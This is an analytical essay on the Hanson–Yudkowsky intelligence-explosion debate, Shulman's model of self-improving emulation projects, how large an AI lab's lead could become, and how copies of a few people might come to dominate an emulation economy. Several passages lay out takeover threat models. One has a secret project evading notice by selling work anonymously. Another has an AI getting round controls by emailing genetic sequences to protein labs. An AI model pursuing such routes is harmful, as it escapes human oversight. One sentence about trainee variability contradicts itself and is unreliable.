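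People reinvest the gains of civilisation slowly, because they have to build factories and teach students. They also couldn't use the gains from farming, science or computers to improve the human brain much. An AI might rewrite its own software in an afternoon, or rent more of the chips that already exist, and then use its improved mind to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky called such a system "prompt critical". He allowed that each further gain in ability might instead take exponentially more work. In that case, a million copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve only slightly more than one, and the process would fizzle out.

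He took his evidence for good returns mainly from evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that adding intelligence was not becoming drastically harder. But in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a small change in the brain might have been enough to cross the threshold at which sharing takes off. If so, humans pulled ahead because they copied one another so well, and their history is a poor precedent for a mind that pulls ahead without sharing what it learns.

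Yudkowsky described two extreme outcomes. In the local one, a few secretive projects have incompatible designs, and one finds a basic improvement that the others lack. Its abilities rise most steeply near the end, so even a rival seven days behind is too late.

In the global outcome, designs are similar enough for AIs to trade improvements, and an AI earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself. Yudkowsky compares this to a novelist who sells a book to thousands of readers and buys other books with the money. He still leaned towards the local outcome because he expected returns high enough to outweigh the other considerations. But the rapid progress of chess programs after programmers began sharing their code had made him take the global outcome more seriously.

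Events since then partly support the global picture on design. Google researchers published the transformer, a way of building neural networks, in 2017, and the leading labs adopted it within a few years. A lab can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, without seeing the other model's code. Distillation is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier claim that AIs of different designs can't easily pass on what they have learned. However, it copies only some abilities and not the method that produced them, so the leader may still find the next improvement first.

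### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson's favourite real example of a self-improving team was led by Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. According to the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Engelbart saw by 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He was years ahead of nearly everyone and was attempting roughly what Hanson's imaginary UberTool planned to do. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

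Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to look at modern software. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the others, including unequal resources, prior wins that make it easier to win again, and "lumpy" designs, whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and reliance on one another's products narrow the gap. He also observed that with more competitors, the best is usually further above the average but closer to the second best, so most firms could fall far behind without a single winner emerging.

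Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added some. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had not. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly quicker but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

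Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 on Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought AI would likely go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, months or a few years. He thought that unless the projects had joined forces beforehand, one of them would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the gap between the first project and the next might be as long as the gaps between countries in building nuclear weapons or rockets. Hanson asked how one project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world was already trying as hard as it could.

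Hanson argued that "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many separate skills, or modules. An AI that innovates well across the whole economy probably needs thousands of good modules, and a small project can't improve them all. He compared the idea of a small project building such an AI alone to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges one for himself and waves it about in the town square. Using better software to build still better software doesn't put a project ahead if outsiders benefit equally. A project that refuses to share its work gives up revenue it could have used to grow.

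A reader answered that big changes often come from a new way to organise what already exists. The shipping container was used with ships and trucks, which already existed, and Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths on his maternity ward by having doctors wash their hands. But these examples don't show that an innovator can take over. Rival shipping lines bought containers too. Semmelweis kept a lead for years, but only because most other doctors refused to believe him. A secretive AI project can hardly count on similar disbelief once its products start to sell.

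Some of Hanson's forecasts have held up better than others. He wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", but AI has advanced far faster than that. He also said that in his nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. The transformer is a good candidate for a counterexample, but Google's rivals were soon using it too, which supports his claim about leaks. The growth of the whole field fits a prediction by J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and futurist who commented on the passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Hall expected AI to develop as aviation did after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France, when people saw that aeroplanes worked and invested heavily, so that the feedback ran through an entire industry.

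### Shulman's model

Shulman expressed the argument for a runaway project as an equation in a November 2008 guest post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He considers a project that has just made the first emulation cheap enough to replace a skilled human. The supply of human experts had limited the project's research, but now that it can copy its engineers, the limit is the number of computers it can run them on.

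The model has three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured as the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project employs h × e researchers, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where e(s) means that efficiency depends on knowledge. Everything turns on how strongly it does. Shulman left the form of e open, but a power law is the natural one to try. Let e = c·s^a, where c is a constant. Then ds/dt = h·c·s^a, and the proportional growth rate is h·c·s^(a−1).

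If a is below 1, the project keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Real efficiency can't do that, because running a mind takes some minimum amount of computing. The formula must break down before that date, though possibly after an enormous rise.

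The table assumes that the first doubling of knowledge takes 12 months in every case, and then gives the project ten times the hardware from the start.

| Exponent a | Time for second doubling | Growth of knowledge in 3 years | Growth in 3 years with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 5-fold | 180-fold |
| 1 | 12 months | 8-fold | about a billion-fold |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 68-fold | past any limit after 4 months |

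Shulman wrote that too little hardware would make self-improvement very slow, and that ten times the amount needed for steady doubling would produce "an immediate explosion". This is slightly misleading. In his equation hardware only multiplies time, so a project with ten times as much goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time. The extra hardware can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, because that depends only on the exponent. But a tenfold difference in pace is enough to leave rivals behind, even when a is 0.5, as the last column shows.

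He thought the workforce would grow much more than tenfold. The project would still have been making good progress with a few thousand employees, many of them mediocre, when it reached its first cheap emulation. It could then run millions of copies of its best people on a nation's server farms. If a thousand times as many researchers work a thousand times as fast, ten years of progress take less than four days.

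Research very probably speeds up by less than the increase in the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, and experiments take time and use computers too. If the rate of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousandfold workforce speeds it up 32-fold, and ten years of progress take nearly four months. The square root also halves the exponent, so a case with a = 1.5 behaves as if a were 0.75, and progress slows down when it would otherwise have exploded. Shulman's model leaves out these diminishing returns, and his conclusion is very sensitive to them.

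The exponent also need not stay the same. Hanson expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude in efficiency easily and then to struggle, which would mean an exponent above 1 for a while and well below 1 afterwards. A project would then get a burst of fast progress, and whether it pulled ahead would depend on whether it passed everyone else before the burst ended.

Locality of place can lead to locality of control through hardware. Shulman expected a government to nationalise any conspicuous project and give it a large share of the country's computers. If the American share of AI computing really is 75%, the US government would have three times as much as the rest of the world combined if it took all of it. Shulman also described how a private project might avoid notice. It could sell music, games and books over the internet without saying who wrote them, or approach a few dozen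 billionaires and executives who could lend it server time. Hanson thought emulations would reach the market in a more ordinary way, with most owners seeking profit.

### Whether a good product brings an edge in improving it

Hanson objected that the model rests on "a basic economic confusion". A firm that can make emulations for less than they sell for will get rich, but being rich doesn't necessarily make it better at finding ways to get richer. Nor does being better at making emulations necessarily make it better at finding ways to lower their cost. The firm can spend its profits on research, but so can anyone else with money.

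Yudkowsky replied that the firm would be using its own emulations as researchers, and getting them "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson answered that the firm would still bear an opportunity cost, the income it gives up by not renting them out. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $5 an hour to run and rents for $100. If the firm keeps her in its own laboratory, it spends $5 and gives up $95 in profit, so she costs it the same $100 that a rival would pay. He added that firms would merge into huge conglomerates if buying from themselves were such a bargain, but that conglomerates often do better when broken up.

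This is correct as long as the firm really does rent out its engineers. If it keeps them all, rivals can't hire one for $100 or any other price, and must compete for the few thousand humans who understand the field. The leader then has a resource that money can't buy. James Miller, an economist who joined the debate, argued that a rival with good prospects could raise whatever it needed on capital markets. That solves a shortage of money and does nothing about a shortage of qualified people. (Shulman's own reply was that lenders need courts to enforce repayment, and no court could collect from a firm that had outgrown the rest of the world.)

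The disagreement is therefore about whether the leader would hold its emulations back, and for how long. Hanson thought the revenue from selling them would be irresistible, even at the risk of leaks. Shulman thought that selling would destroy a monopoly that was growing more valuable by the month. AI companies have mostly behaved as Hanson predicted. Anthropic had released a model as advanced as Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of users by the time the government intervened. But companies also avoid much of the choice by renting out their models' work and keeping the code, an option Yudkowsky mentioned in passing in 2008. This lets a lab collect revenue without revealing its design, and give its own researchers the newest model before customers get it. That helps the leader more than Hanson allowed, although rivals can rent the same model for their own research.

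### How much a lead is worth

As of March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing available to run AI models is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability is falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

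That forecast is about the whole world, and it could come true with dozens of labs level with one another. The hardware part of the 25-fold growth depends on chip factories that many customers share. The tenfold part comes largely from better methods, which a lab can try to keep secret, so efficiency, Shulman's e, is where a gap could open.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with published weights matched the best closed models after about three months on average. This is an imperfect measure of how fast secrets leak, since a follower may rediscover a method independently, and a closed lab may have something better that it hasn't released. But it suggests a short delay. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.2. If that growth ran ten times faster but imitation still took three months, the lead would be a factor of about 3,000. Leaks therefore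 protect laggards only if they speed up along with everything else. Some channels probably would, because AI can help a rival work out how a product was made, but others, such as an engineer changing jobs, are limited by how fast people act.

If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% larger stays 10% larger. If each instead followed the accelerating curve that Roodman fitted to world history, and they exchanged no ideas, the larger country would be about 2.6 times the size of its rival by the time it had grown 100-fold, and about 60 times by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. It would not have to attack or sabotage its rival to gain this lead. Trade and imitation would shrink the gap, so a leading country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to restrict both. That gives other countries a reason to worry about rules like the one on chips.

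Even a very large lead in research isn't automatically a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, but it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and American leaders were reluctant to fight another war. A project with a very capable AI might likewise lack factories, soldiers or legal authority, and its own government could cut off its electricity. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to get round such obstacles by inventing its own means of production, for example by emailing genetic sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. If that is possible, a lead in research quickly turns into material power, but if the AI has to wait for people to build things, others have time to catch up or stop it.

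## Why a few people could supply most emulations

Lineage could become highly concentrated even if no country or project pulled far ahead. Thousands of rival firms, each looking for the best worker it could afford, might all hire copies of the same few people. Hanson expects this, although it breaks the pattern he found in earlier transitions, in which the first movers gained less each time. In the second chapter of *The Age of Em*, his book on emulations, he acknowledges that the gains from this transition would be more unequal than those from recent ones, because descendants of a tiny fraction of humans would dominate the new society.

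### From one trainee to a million workers

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) predicts that when profit-seeking firms choose whom to scan for emulated workers, they would look for the smartest and most conscientious people, and for those who adapt best to life as an emulation.

Copying changes the economics of training. A law firm today has to train every lawyer separately. As Hanson told Gizmodo, one emulation could learn to be a good lawyer and then become a billion good lawyers. If the training cost $10 million, that would be a cent per copy. The firm could put a hundred candidates through equally expensive courses, discard ninety-nine of them, and still spend only a dollar per copy. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects employers to want trainees whose results vary widely, because a bad trainee wastes only one course while copies of a brilliant one can fill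 a whole occupation. He expects them to want workers whose results vary little.

Copying also pushes wages down. As long as a job pays more than it costs to run one more emulation, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of labour, and the wage falls until hardly any profit remains. Hanson estimates that by the time firms had scanned 1,000 competing people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Computing is then a large part of a worker's cost, and employers compare people by how much they produce per dollar of computing.

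### What a 5% edge is worth

Suppose Alice and Ben are both auditors, and a copy of either costs $1 an hour to run. Each copy of Ben checks 100 invoices an hour, and each copy of Alice checks 105. Ben's copies can't charge less than $1 per 100 invoices for long, but Alice's can charge as little as 95.2 cents. If Alice's copies charge 99 cents, every buyer who cares only about price will hire them, and Ben's clan will lose the entire occupation.

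Two human auditors who differ by 5% can both find work. Alice can work only so many hours a week, and when her time runs out, firms hire Ben and pay him slightly less. Once firms can copy Alice, her hours are no longer limited.

Alice's clan can do all the auditing no matter who receives the extra five cents an hour. If a company owns the rights to her scan, it can charge a licence fee of just under 5%. At 10%, her copies would cost $1.05 per 100 invoices, and Ben's would take the market. If her copies are free and agree on a wage, they can keep the money. If they compete with one another, they will bid their wage down to $1 and their customers will get the saving. If a thousand auditing firms each employed a thousandth of the clan, there would be one effective original and a thousand effective controllers.

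A reader of Overcoming Bias thought Alice's copies would certainly compete with one another, since one would always work for a cent less if the alternative was not to exist. Hanson answers in the blog's post *Boost For Being Best* that a clan of copies that couldn't negotiate as a unit would never recover what it had spent on training and marketing, and would die out. Whether a clan can negotiate as a unit depends on how well its copies cooperate, but Alice displaces Ben either way, provided that somebody pays for her training.

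The same post gives a reason to think that 5% is a realistic figure. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 billion people will be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average and about 0.15 above the second best. Hanson uses the spread of present-day wages to convert these distances into productivity, and estimates that the best person in the world at a task produces four to five times as much as the median person, over 3% more than the second best and 5% more than the third best. Ben would therefore be out of work even though he was the third-best auditor in the world. Hanson thinks the true gaps are probably wider, because most abilities have more extreme cases than a bell curve allows. If the best clan took its advantage as leisure, a 3% lead would give its members about 20 extra minutes off in a ten-hour day.

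A lead this small decides the outcome only if competition is fierce. If Alice's copies demanded $2 an hour, Ben's could undercut them and still make a good profit. Wages at four times the cost of hardware would easily allow this kind of undercutting, so the early market might support many more clans than the later one. Employers must also be able to detect a 5% difference, which is hard with human workers because luck and circumstances vary. It would be easier with emulations, since a firm could give a thousand copies of each candidate the same week's work and compare the averages.

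### Whom firms would choose

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks firms would instead make most emulations from the most "robot-like" humans, whom his review for Econlib describes as humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that docility makes commercial sense because the owner of a docile slave doesn't have to spend anything on threats. If most emulations were this docile, he argued, most of Hanson's detailed predictions would be wrong, because Hanson reasons from how ordinary people behave.

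Caplan also thinks that having few originals would make coercion more effective. He explains in *The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that slave owners who don't know what each worker can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who are already doing their best. He also suggests there that an owner of copies could get better information by giving a few dozen of them life-or-death incentives, and could then hold the rest to what those few achieve.

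Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threats of pain don't motivate these people. He added in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had consulted dozens of productivity studies for the book, and none suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. In *The Future of Slavery*, he found that docility goes with agreeableness, which tends to make people more productive, but even more with neuroticism, which makes them less productive. Caplan objected that such studies cover workers who are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death. But they also had stolen American designs, so it's hard to tell how much the fear contributed.

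This disagreement matters little for lineage, because docile people also differ in ability, and the best docile auditor would displace the second best just as Alice displaces Ben. It matters more for control, because Caplan expects biological humans to own all the emulations and the emulations to own nothing. A clan could then do most of the world's work without controlling any of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, accepts the basic mechanism in his review on Slate Star Codex. In his example, Google has a thousand openings for programmers and fills them all with copies of one very smart and hard-working woman. He worries that this would make refusing on moral grounds useless, because if 99% of people found some working condition intolerable, firms could copy people from the remaining 1%. He also expects employers to adjust emulated minds, for example with the equivalent of a stimulant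 that has no side effects, until workers can't think about anything except the task.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what Alexander expects employers to remove is useful. Breaks improve people's work, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help workers get things done together. Hanson points out that Alexander held a demanding full-time job and also wrote long essays, so an emulation economy would want many copies of him much as he was. This argument is persuasive for long careers but less so for what *The Age of Em* calls "spurs", copies that do one short task and then end or retire, because a worker who will exist for an hour has little use for work friendships. Hanson expects most emulations at any given time to be spurs.

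### Hanson's forecast

Hanson's forecasts of concentration vary greatly with what he is measuring. In an early 2012 post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that most emulations would come from a few hundred well-known clans and live in a handful of cities, while firms would come in all sizes. He thought that probably no person, clan, firm, city or nation would have more than a third of the relevant total. In the 2012 talk he suggested that "maybe 300 humans" would be the originals and that the richest holder would have 3% of all wealth. By 2016 he was predicting that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose originals would be only about one in seven million people.

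| What people or wealth are divided among | Exponent today | Exponent among emulations | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families, later clans | about 2 | below 1 | Most emulations come from a few hundred originals |
| Cities | about 1 | below 1 | Most emulations live in a handful of cities |
| Firms | about 1 | about 1 | All sizes matter equally |
| Individual owners | about 1.4 | about 1 | The richest holds 3% to 4% of wealth |

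(Hanson gives no number for the exponents below 1, but his description of a few dominant clans and cities implies them.)

The exponent, α, describes how quickly groups become rarer as their size increases. In a power law, the number of groups larger than size x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1 for cities, half as many have over two million people as have over one million. Cities of two to four million are then half as common as cities of one to two million but twice as big, so both ranges contain the same total number of people. If α is 2, doubling x leaves only a quarter as many groups, and most people are in small ones. If α is 0.5, doubling x still leaves 71% as many groups, and the few largest contain most of the people.

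The same rule can be expressed by rank. The group ranked r has a size proportional to r^(−1/α), so the share of the largest among n groups is

largest share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−1/α) + 3^(−1/α) + … + n^(−1/α))

For seven billion people, this formula gives the richest person 0.04% of all wealth if the exponent is 1.4, and about 4% if it is 1. These shares match the figures in the Overcoming Bias post *Future Wealth Inequity*, where Hanson compares a fortune of $75 billion with one of $7.5 trillion in a world worth $200 trillion. Under the formula, a larger population reduces the top share. With seven trillion emulations and an exponent of 1, the richest would have 3.3%, close to the 3% in Hanson's talk.

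Hanson expects the exponent for wealth to fall because emulations don't have to die. Rich humans spend more as they get richer and eventually leave their money to heirs with different habits. An emulation that can afford its hardware could reinvest most of its income indefinitely, as some firms do now.

As evidence about clans, Hanson cites a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, each with at least 1% of its market. The exponent was below 1 in 83% of the 48 product categories where its estimate was statistically significant. The largest brand had 75% of its market. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. The analogy is loose, but it may well understate the concentration, because a popular brand needs new factories to grow, while a popular emulation needs only general-purpose computers.

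A forecast of 300 clans also doesn't specify how equal in size they would be. The largest would have 16% of all emulations with an exponent of 1 and 61% with an exponent of 0.5, and the effective number of clans would be 24 and 2.5 respectively. Hanson's limit of a third implies an exponent of at least about 0.7. That limit is plausible for the economy as a whole, since the best lawyer is unlikely to be the best plumber too, but the brand data suggest that one clan could have far more than a third of the emulations in a single occupation.

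Traffic helps limit the size of cities today. Emulations could meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so Hanson thinks most might live in a few huge cities or even just one. In *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), Caplan objected that working from home has so far done little to make cities bigger. Hanson replied that virtual meetings would be an almost perfect substitute for physical ones at short distances, but that fast minds would find the delay at longer distances a nuisance.

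Firms are harder to predict. Hanson thinks they have their present exponent because a firm does badly when it tries to handle too many product categories at once, and emulation might weaken that limit. In a company of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, one emulation running 21 times faster than the rest could replace the top 21 managers and remove the need for meetings between them. Hanson therefore expects larger firms. He adds that if a new management method let firms handle many more kinds of product, the world's firms might merge into a few. Control would then become as concentrated as lineage, but because of better management rather than kinship among workers.

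Ownership could also become more concentrated. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that the top clans would slowly gain a larger share of both capital and jobs. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that if machines fully replace labour, the people who are richest at the transition, or their heirs, could eventually own almost everything unless governments tax capital heavily worldwide. If he is right, Hanson's forecast understates how concentrated wealth could become, though the owners need not be related to the workers.

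### What would spread lineage more widely

Alice's 5% lead is an average, and her lead will vary from task to task. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, Ben is the better choice for about 16% of tasks. His share rises to 31% if the standard deviation is 10 points and falls below 1% if it is 2 points. An economy with many specialised jobs therefore has room for more clans. Hanson expects large clans to supply the mass markets and small ones to serve niches, where a firm can't spread the cost of training over as many copies. Innovation might be one such niche. Caplan asked whether workers copied from so few people would still produce the steady flow of small improvements that Hanson expects, and a firm that shared his doubt would have a reason to pay for an unusual mind.

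Changing skills would not necessarily open jobs to new lineages. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible after a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger ones. But the younger ones could come from an earlier saved copy of the same original, so the same lineage would keep the jobs. A new lineage would have a chance when the work changed so much that a different person became the best at it. That would probably be rare for emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, since they could finish a century-long career in about five weeks. The main opportunity for new lineages may come early. Hanson expects firms to begin by scanning people at the peak of their careers, and only later to scan young people who learn better.

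Some of the best candidates would refuse. Hanson notes in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first originals must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Firms would replace anyone who refused with the next-best person, so refusal alone would change who the originals are but not increase their number. The best auditor also couldn't demand much for agreeing if somebody only 3% worse would do it for nothing. Emulations would come from more people if originals agreed to be scanned but limited the number of copies. If Alice allowed only a million, the rest of the work would go to copies of others.

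A law could impose the same limit on everyone. With a maximum of 10 million copies each, a population of 10 billion emulations would need at least 1,000 originals. But a city that ignored the law could offer cheaper labour than its neighbours. Hanson thinks effective limits on copying would require strong global coordination and extensive surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

Tastes could favor either a few types of emulation or many. Hanson thinks people would prefer to deal with a few hundred types they already know, much as foragers knew everyone in their band. You might never have met a particular copy of George, but you would know George's history and what he likes. Such a preference would keep unfamiliar clans out even if they were slightly better at the job.

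On the other hand, Hanson expects emulations to find it awkward to work in a team with two copies of the same person. This could matter more than anything else on the list. If everyone worked in teams of 100 without duplicates, no clan could fill more than 1% of the places, and there would have to be at least 100 clans. However, Hanson also describes a software developer who splits into copies, each of whom writes one part of a program. Firms that found this cheaper than a mixed team would have good reason to use copies despite the awkwardness.

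### What could narrow lineage to one person

One person scanned early might supply most emulations, at least for a while. Emulation needs fast computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells, and Hanson thinks the order in which they arrive matters. If computers come last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming, presumably because running an emulation would become affordable only gradually. If scanning comes last, cheap hardware would already be available to run copies of the first person scanned. At a thousand times human speed, a head start of one month would give her copies 83 years of experience. They could learn many different jobs before anyone else was scanned, and a newcomer with 5% more talent would have to train for a long time to outperform them. But the training would be needed for only one newcomer, who could then be copied, so the first person's copies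 might not keep their lead for long unless something else protected it.

Exclusive rights could provide that protection. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander imagined researchers who modify an emulation to do the same work with 10% less computing. If they charged its copies 5% of their wages, employers would still save money, and the researchers would collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until somebody did better. Rights to one mind are worth only its lead over the next best, as with Alice's licence fee. Exclusive rights to the scanning process would be far more valuable, because the owner could decide who else gets scanned.

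Giving the rights away could also concentrate lineage, but it would spread control. Hanson expects some people to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and run. If Ben did this while the owner of Alice's scan insisted on a 10% fee, nearly all of the world's auditors would be copies of Ben, but anyone could run one and nobody would own the clan.

A project might also copy only its own staff, or only its founder. This would put it at a disadvantage in an open market. On the distribution Hanson uses, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen people is only about half as productive as the best of 10 billion. A laboratory's staff aren't a random sample, so its handicap would be smaller, but it could easily be more than the 5% that ruined Ben. The project could survive this handicap as long as it was the only one with emulations, and it might accept it to have workers it trusted. Once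 rivals could scan anyone they liked, the project's clan would shrink unless it recruited outsiders or kept its rivals out of the market by force or law.

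## Why copies of one person need not act as one agent

A project that copies its founder presumably hopes for workers who share her purposes and stand by one another. Hanson warned, in his remark about twins and factions, that it might not get them. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he added that profit-seeking firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that few such people would be "pathologically loyal". Shulman replied that the copies would know they had to hold their cartel together for a time to avoid a ruinous free-for-all. He wrote that they could decide by something like a vote and use force on any copy that disobeyed.

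That reply relies on voting and force as well as common descent. It describes a government whose citizens are copies, and whether the copies would set up and obey such a government depends on what copying gives them at the start.

### What a clan would need to be a singleton

To be the single agency at the top of a world order, a clan of copies would need aims its members can pursue together and enough common information to see what those aims require. It would also need a way to choose one course when members favour several, and the power to make dissenting copies comply and to defeat any outsider who resisted.

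| What a singleton needs | What copying supplies |
|---|---|
| Shared aims | The same wishes at first, including some that set copies against one another |
| Shared information | Everything the original knew, but nothing that any copy has learned since |
| A way to decide | The same habits of thought, but no vote, leader or court |
| Power over members | None |
| Power over outsiders | Numbers, but no weapons, money or legal authority |

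The copies could gain power from their numbers if they acted together, for example by going on strike. But if they work for 1,000 different owners, they would have to organise across all of them, and each owner could switch off the copies running on its machines.

In his review for Econlib, Caplan doubts that copies would organise. He writes that if emulations are as docile as he expects, they will belong to their owners' teams and have no reason to form clans. Two copies with rival owners would then work against each other as hard as they could, and a more loyal temperament would make them cooperate less.

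### Copies who want the same job

Suppose Alice, the auditor whose clan took over invoice checking, has just been copied. Both Alices want the city to build a sea wall, and both want to run the audit department. If the city builds the wall, both get what they want, but only one of them can have the job. Both think "I want to run the department", but "I" refers to a different person in each case, so copying has created a conflict that the original Alice never had.

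Whether copies of one person act as one agent depends partly on which values they share. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about Shulman's later work, observed that shared values do little to unite emulations if they all believe the individual is paramount or are all psychopaths. The hypothetical AI copies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* avoid this problem because they all aim to serve the same particular person.

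Most people are neither saints nor psychopaths, so the question is how much one copy would care about another. Suppose one copy of Alice can take 60 units of welfare from another at a cost of 80 to the victim, perhaps by claiming credit for work that the other needs for a promotion. If she gives the other's welfare a weight of w, where 1 means she cares about it as much as her own, the theft is worth

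60 − 80w

to her. This is positive whenever w is below 0.75, so she refrains only if she weighs the other's welfare at more than three-quarters of her own. A copy with a weight of 0.7 cares more about her twin than most people care about anyone outside their family, and she still takes the credit. The clan as a whole loses 20.

Now suppose each copy has the same chance to take from the other. The table lists copy A's result first and copy B's second.

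| | B refrains | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −80, 60 |
| A takes | 60, −80 | −20, −20 |

Whatever B does, A is 60 better off if she takes, and the same is true of B. If both take, they each lose 20, when they could have lost nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't require selfishness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the members of a group may all do worse by rationally pursuing their goals, whatever those goals are, than if they had not. The table would look the same if each copy of Alice were willing to give up her own promotion but devoted to her own team, whose jobs might depend on beating the other team.

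Some philosophers think that a copy ought to care about another copy as much as about herself. In Derek Parfit's "Branch Line" case, a machine makes a replica of a man on Mars but leaves the man on Earth with a failing heart and only days to live. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise Parfit's conclusion: the replica is somebody else, but the man has as much reason to be specially concerned about the replica as about his own future. An emulation who was convinced of this would give another copy a weight of 1 and would never take the 60. But the replica on Mars is the dying man's successor, and it is much easier to wish a successor well than someone who is alive at the same time and wants the same promotion.

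### Hamilton's rule among clones

Evolutionary theory offers another reason to expect devotion between copies. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour helping others at one's own expense. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, give his rule as

C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their degree of relatedness. Costs and benefits are measured in reproduction, since a gene can spread through the children of relatives who carry it as well as through one's own. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for identical twins.

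If the numbers in Alice's example stood for offspring, refraining from taking would leave her with 60 fewer and the other copy with 80 more. Under the rule, she should refrain if 60 is less than 80r, which means r must be above 0.75, the same threshold as before. So an ordinary sister should take and an identical twin should refrain. At a relatedness of 1, any sacrifice is worthwhile if the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

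The cells of a body come close to acting as one agent. The Templeton Foundation (2020) notes that about forty trillion of them give up any descendants of their own for the sake of the few sperm or egg cells that reach the next generation. But natural selection has shaped those cells for hundreds of millions of years to live among clones, and most of them have no other way to pass on their genes. Even so, some mutate, multiply at the body's expense and become cancers.

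Human motives evolved under different conditions. Only about one birth in 250 produces identical twins, so our ancestors hardly ever met anyone with a relatedness of 1, and selection had little opportunity to produce a special devotion to such people. People also can't perceive genes directly. They become attached to those who grew up with them or resemble them, and for most of human history those were mostly brothers and sisters. If an emulation felt towards her copy roughly what siblings are supposed to feel, her weight would be about 0.5 and she would take the 60.

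Hamilton's reasoning also doesn't help when all the parties are copies, because the genes they share gain nothing if one Alice helps a second at the expense of a third. Emulations would in any case reproduce when somebody paid for a copy, so selection would favour whatever traits buyers wanted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that this selection would favour self-sacrificing superorganisms. He may be right, but the first emulations would start with the motives of ordinary humans.

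### Evidence from identical twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies of a person that we can study. Tornero and colleagues used telephone interviews with 1,443 twins from the Spanish region of Murcia, aged 47 to 73, who rated statements from 0 to 10. For "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life", identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. The gap is about a sixth of the standard deviation, so the two groups overlap almost entirely. Women averaged 8.21 and men 7.14, a difference more than twice as large. Identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly on questions about hitting people who threatened or insulted their twin.

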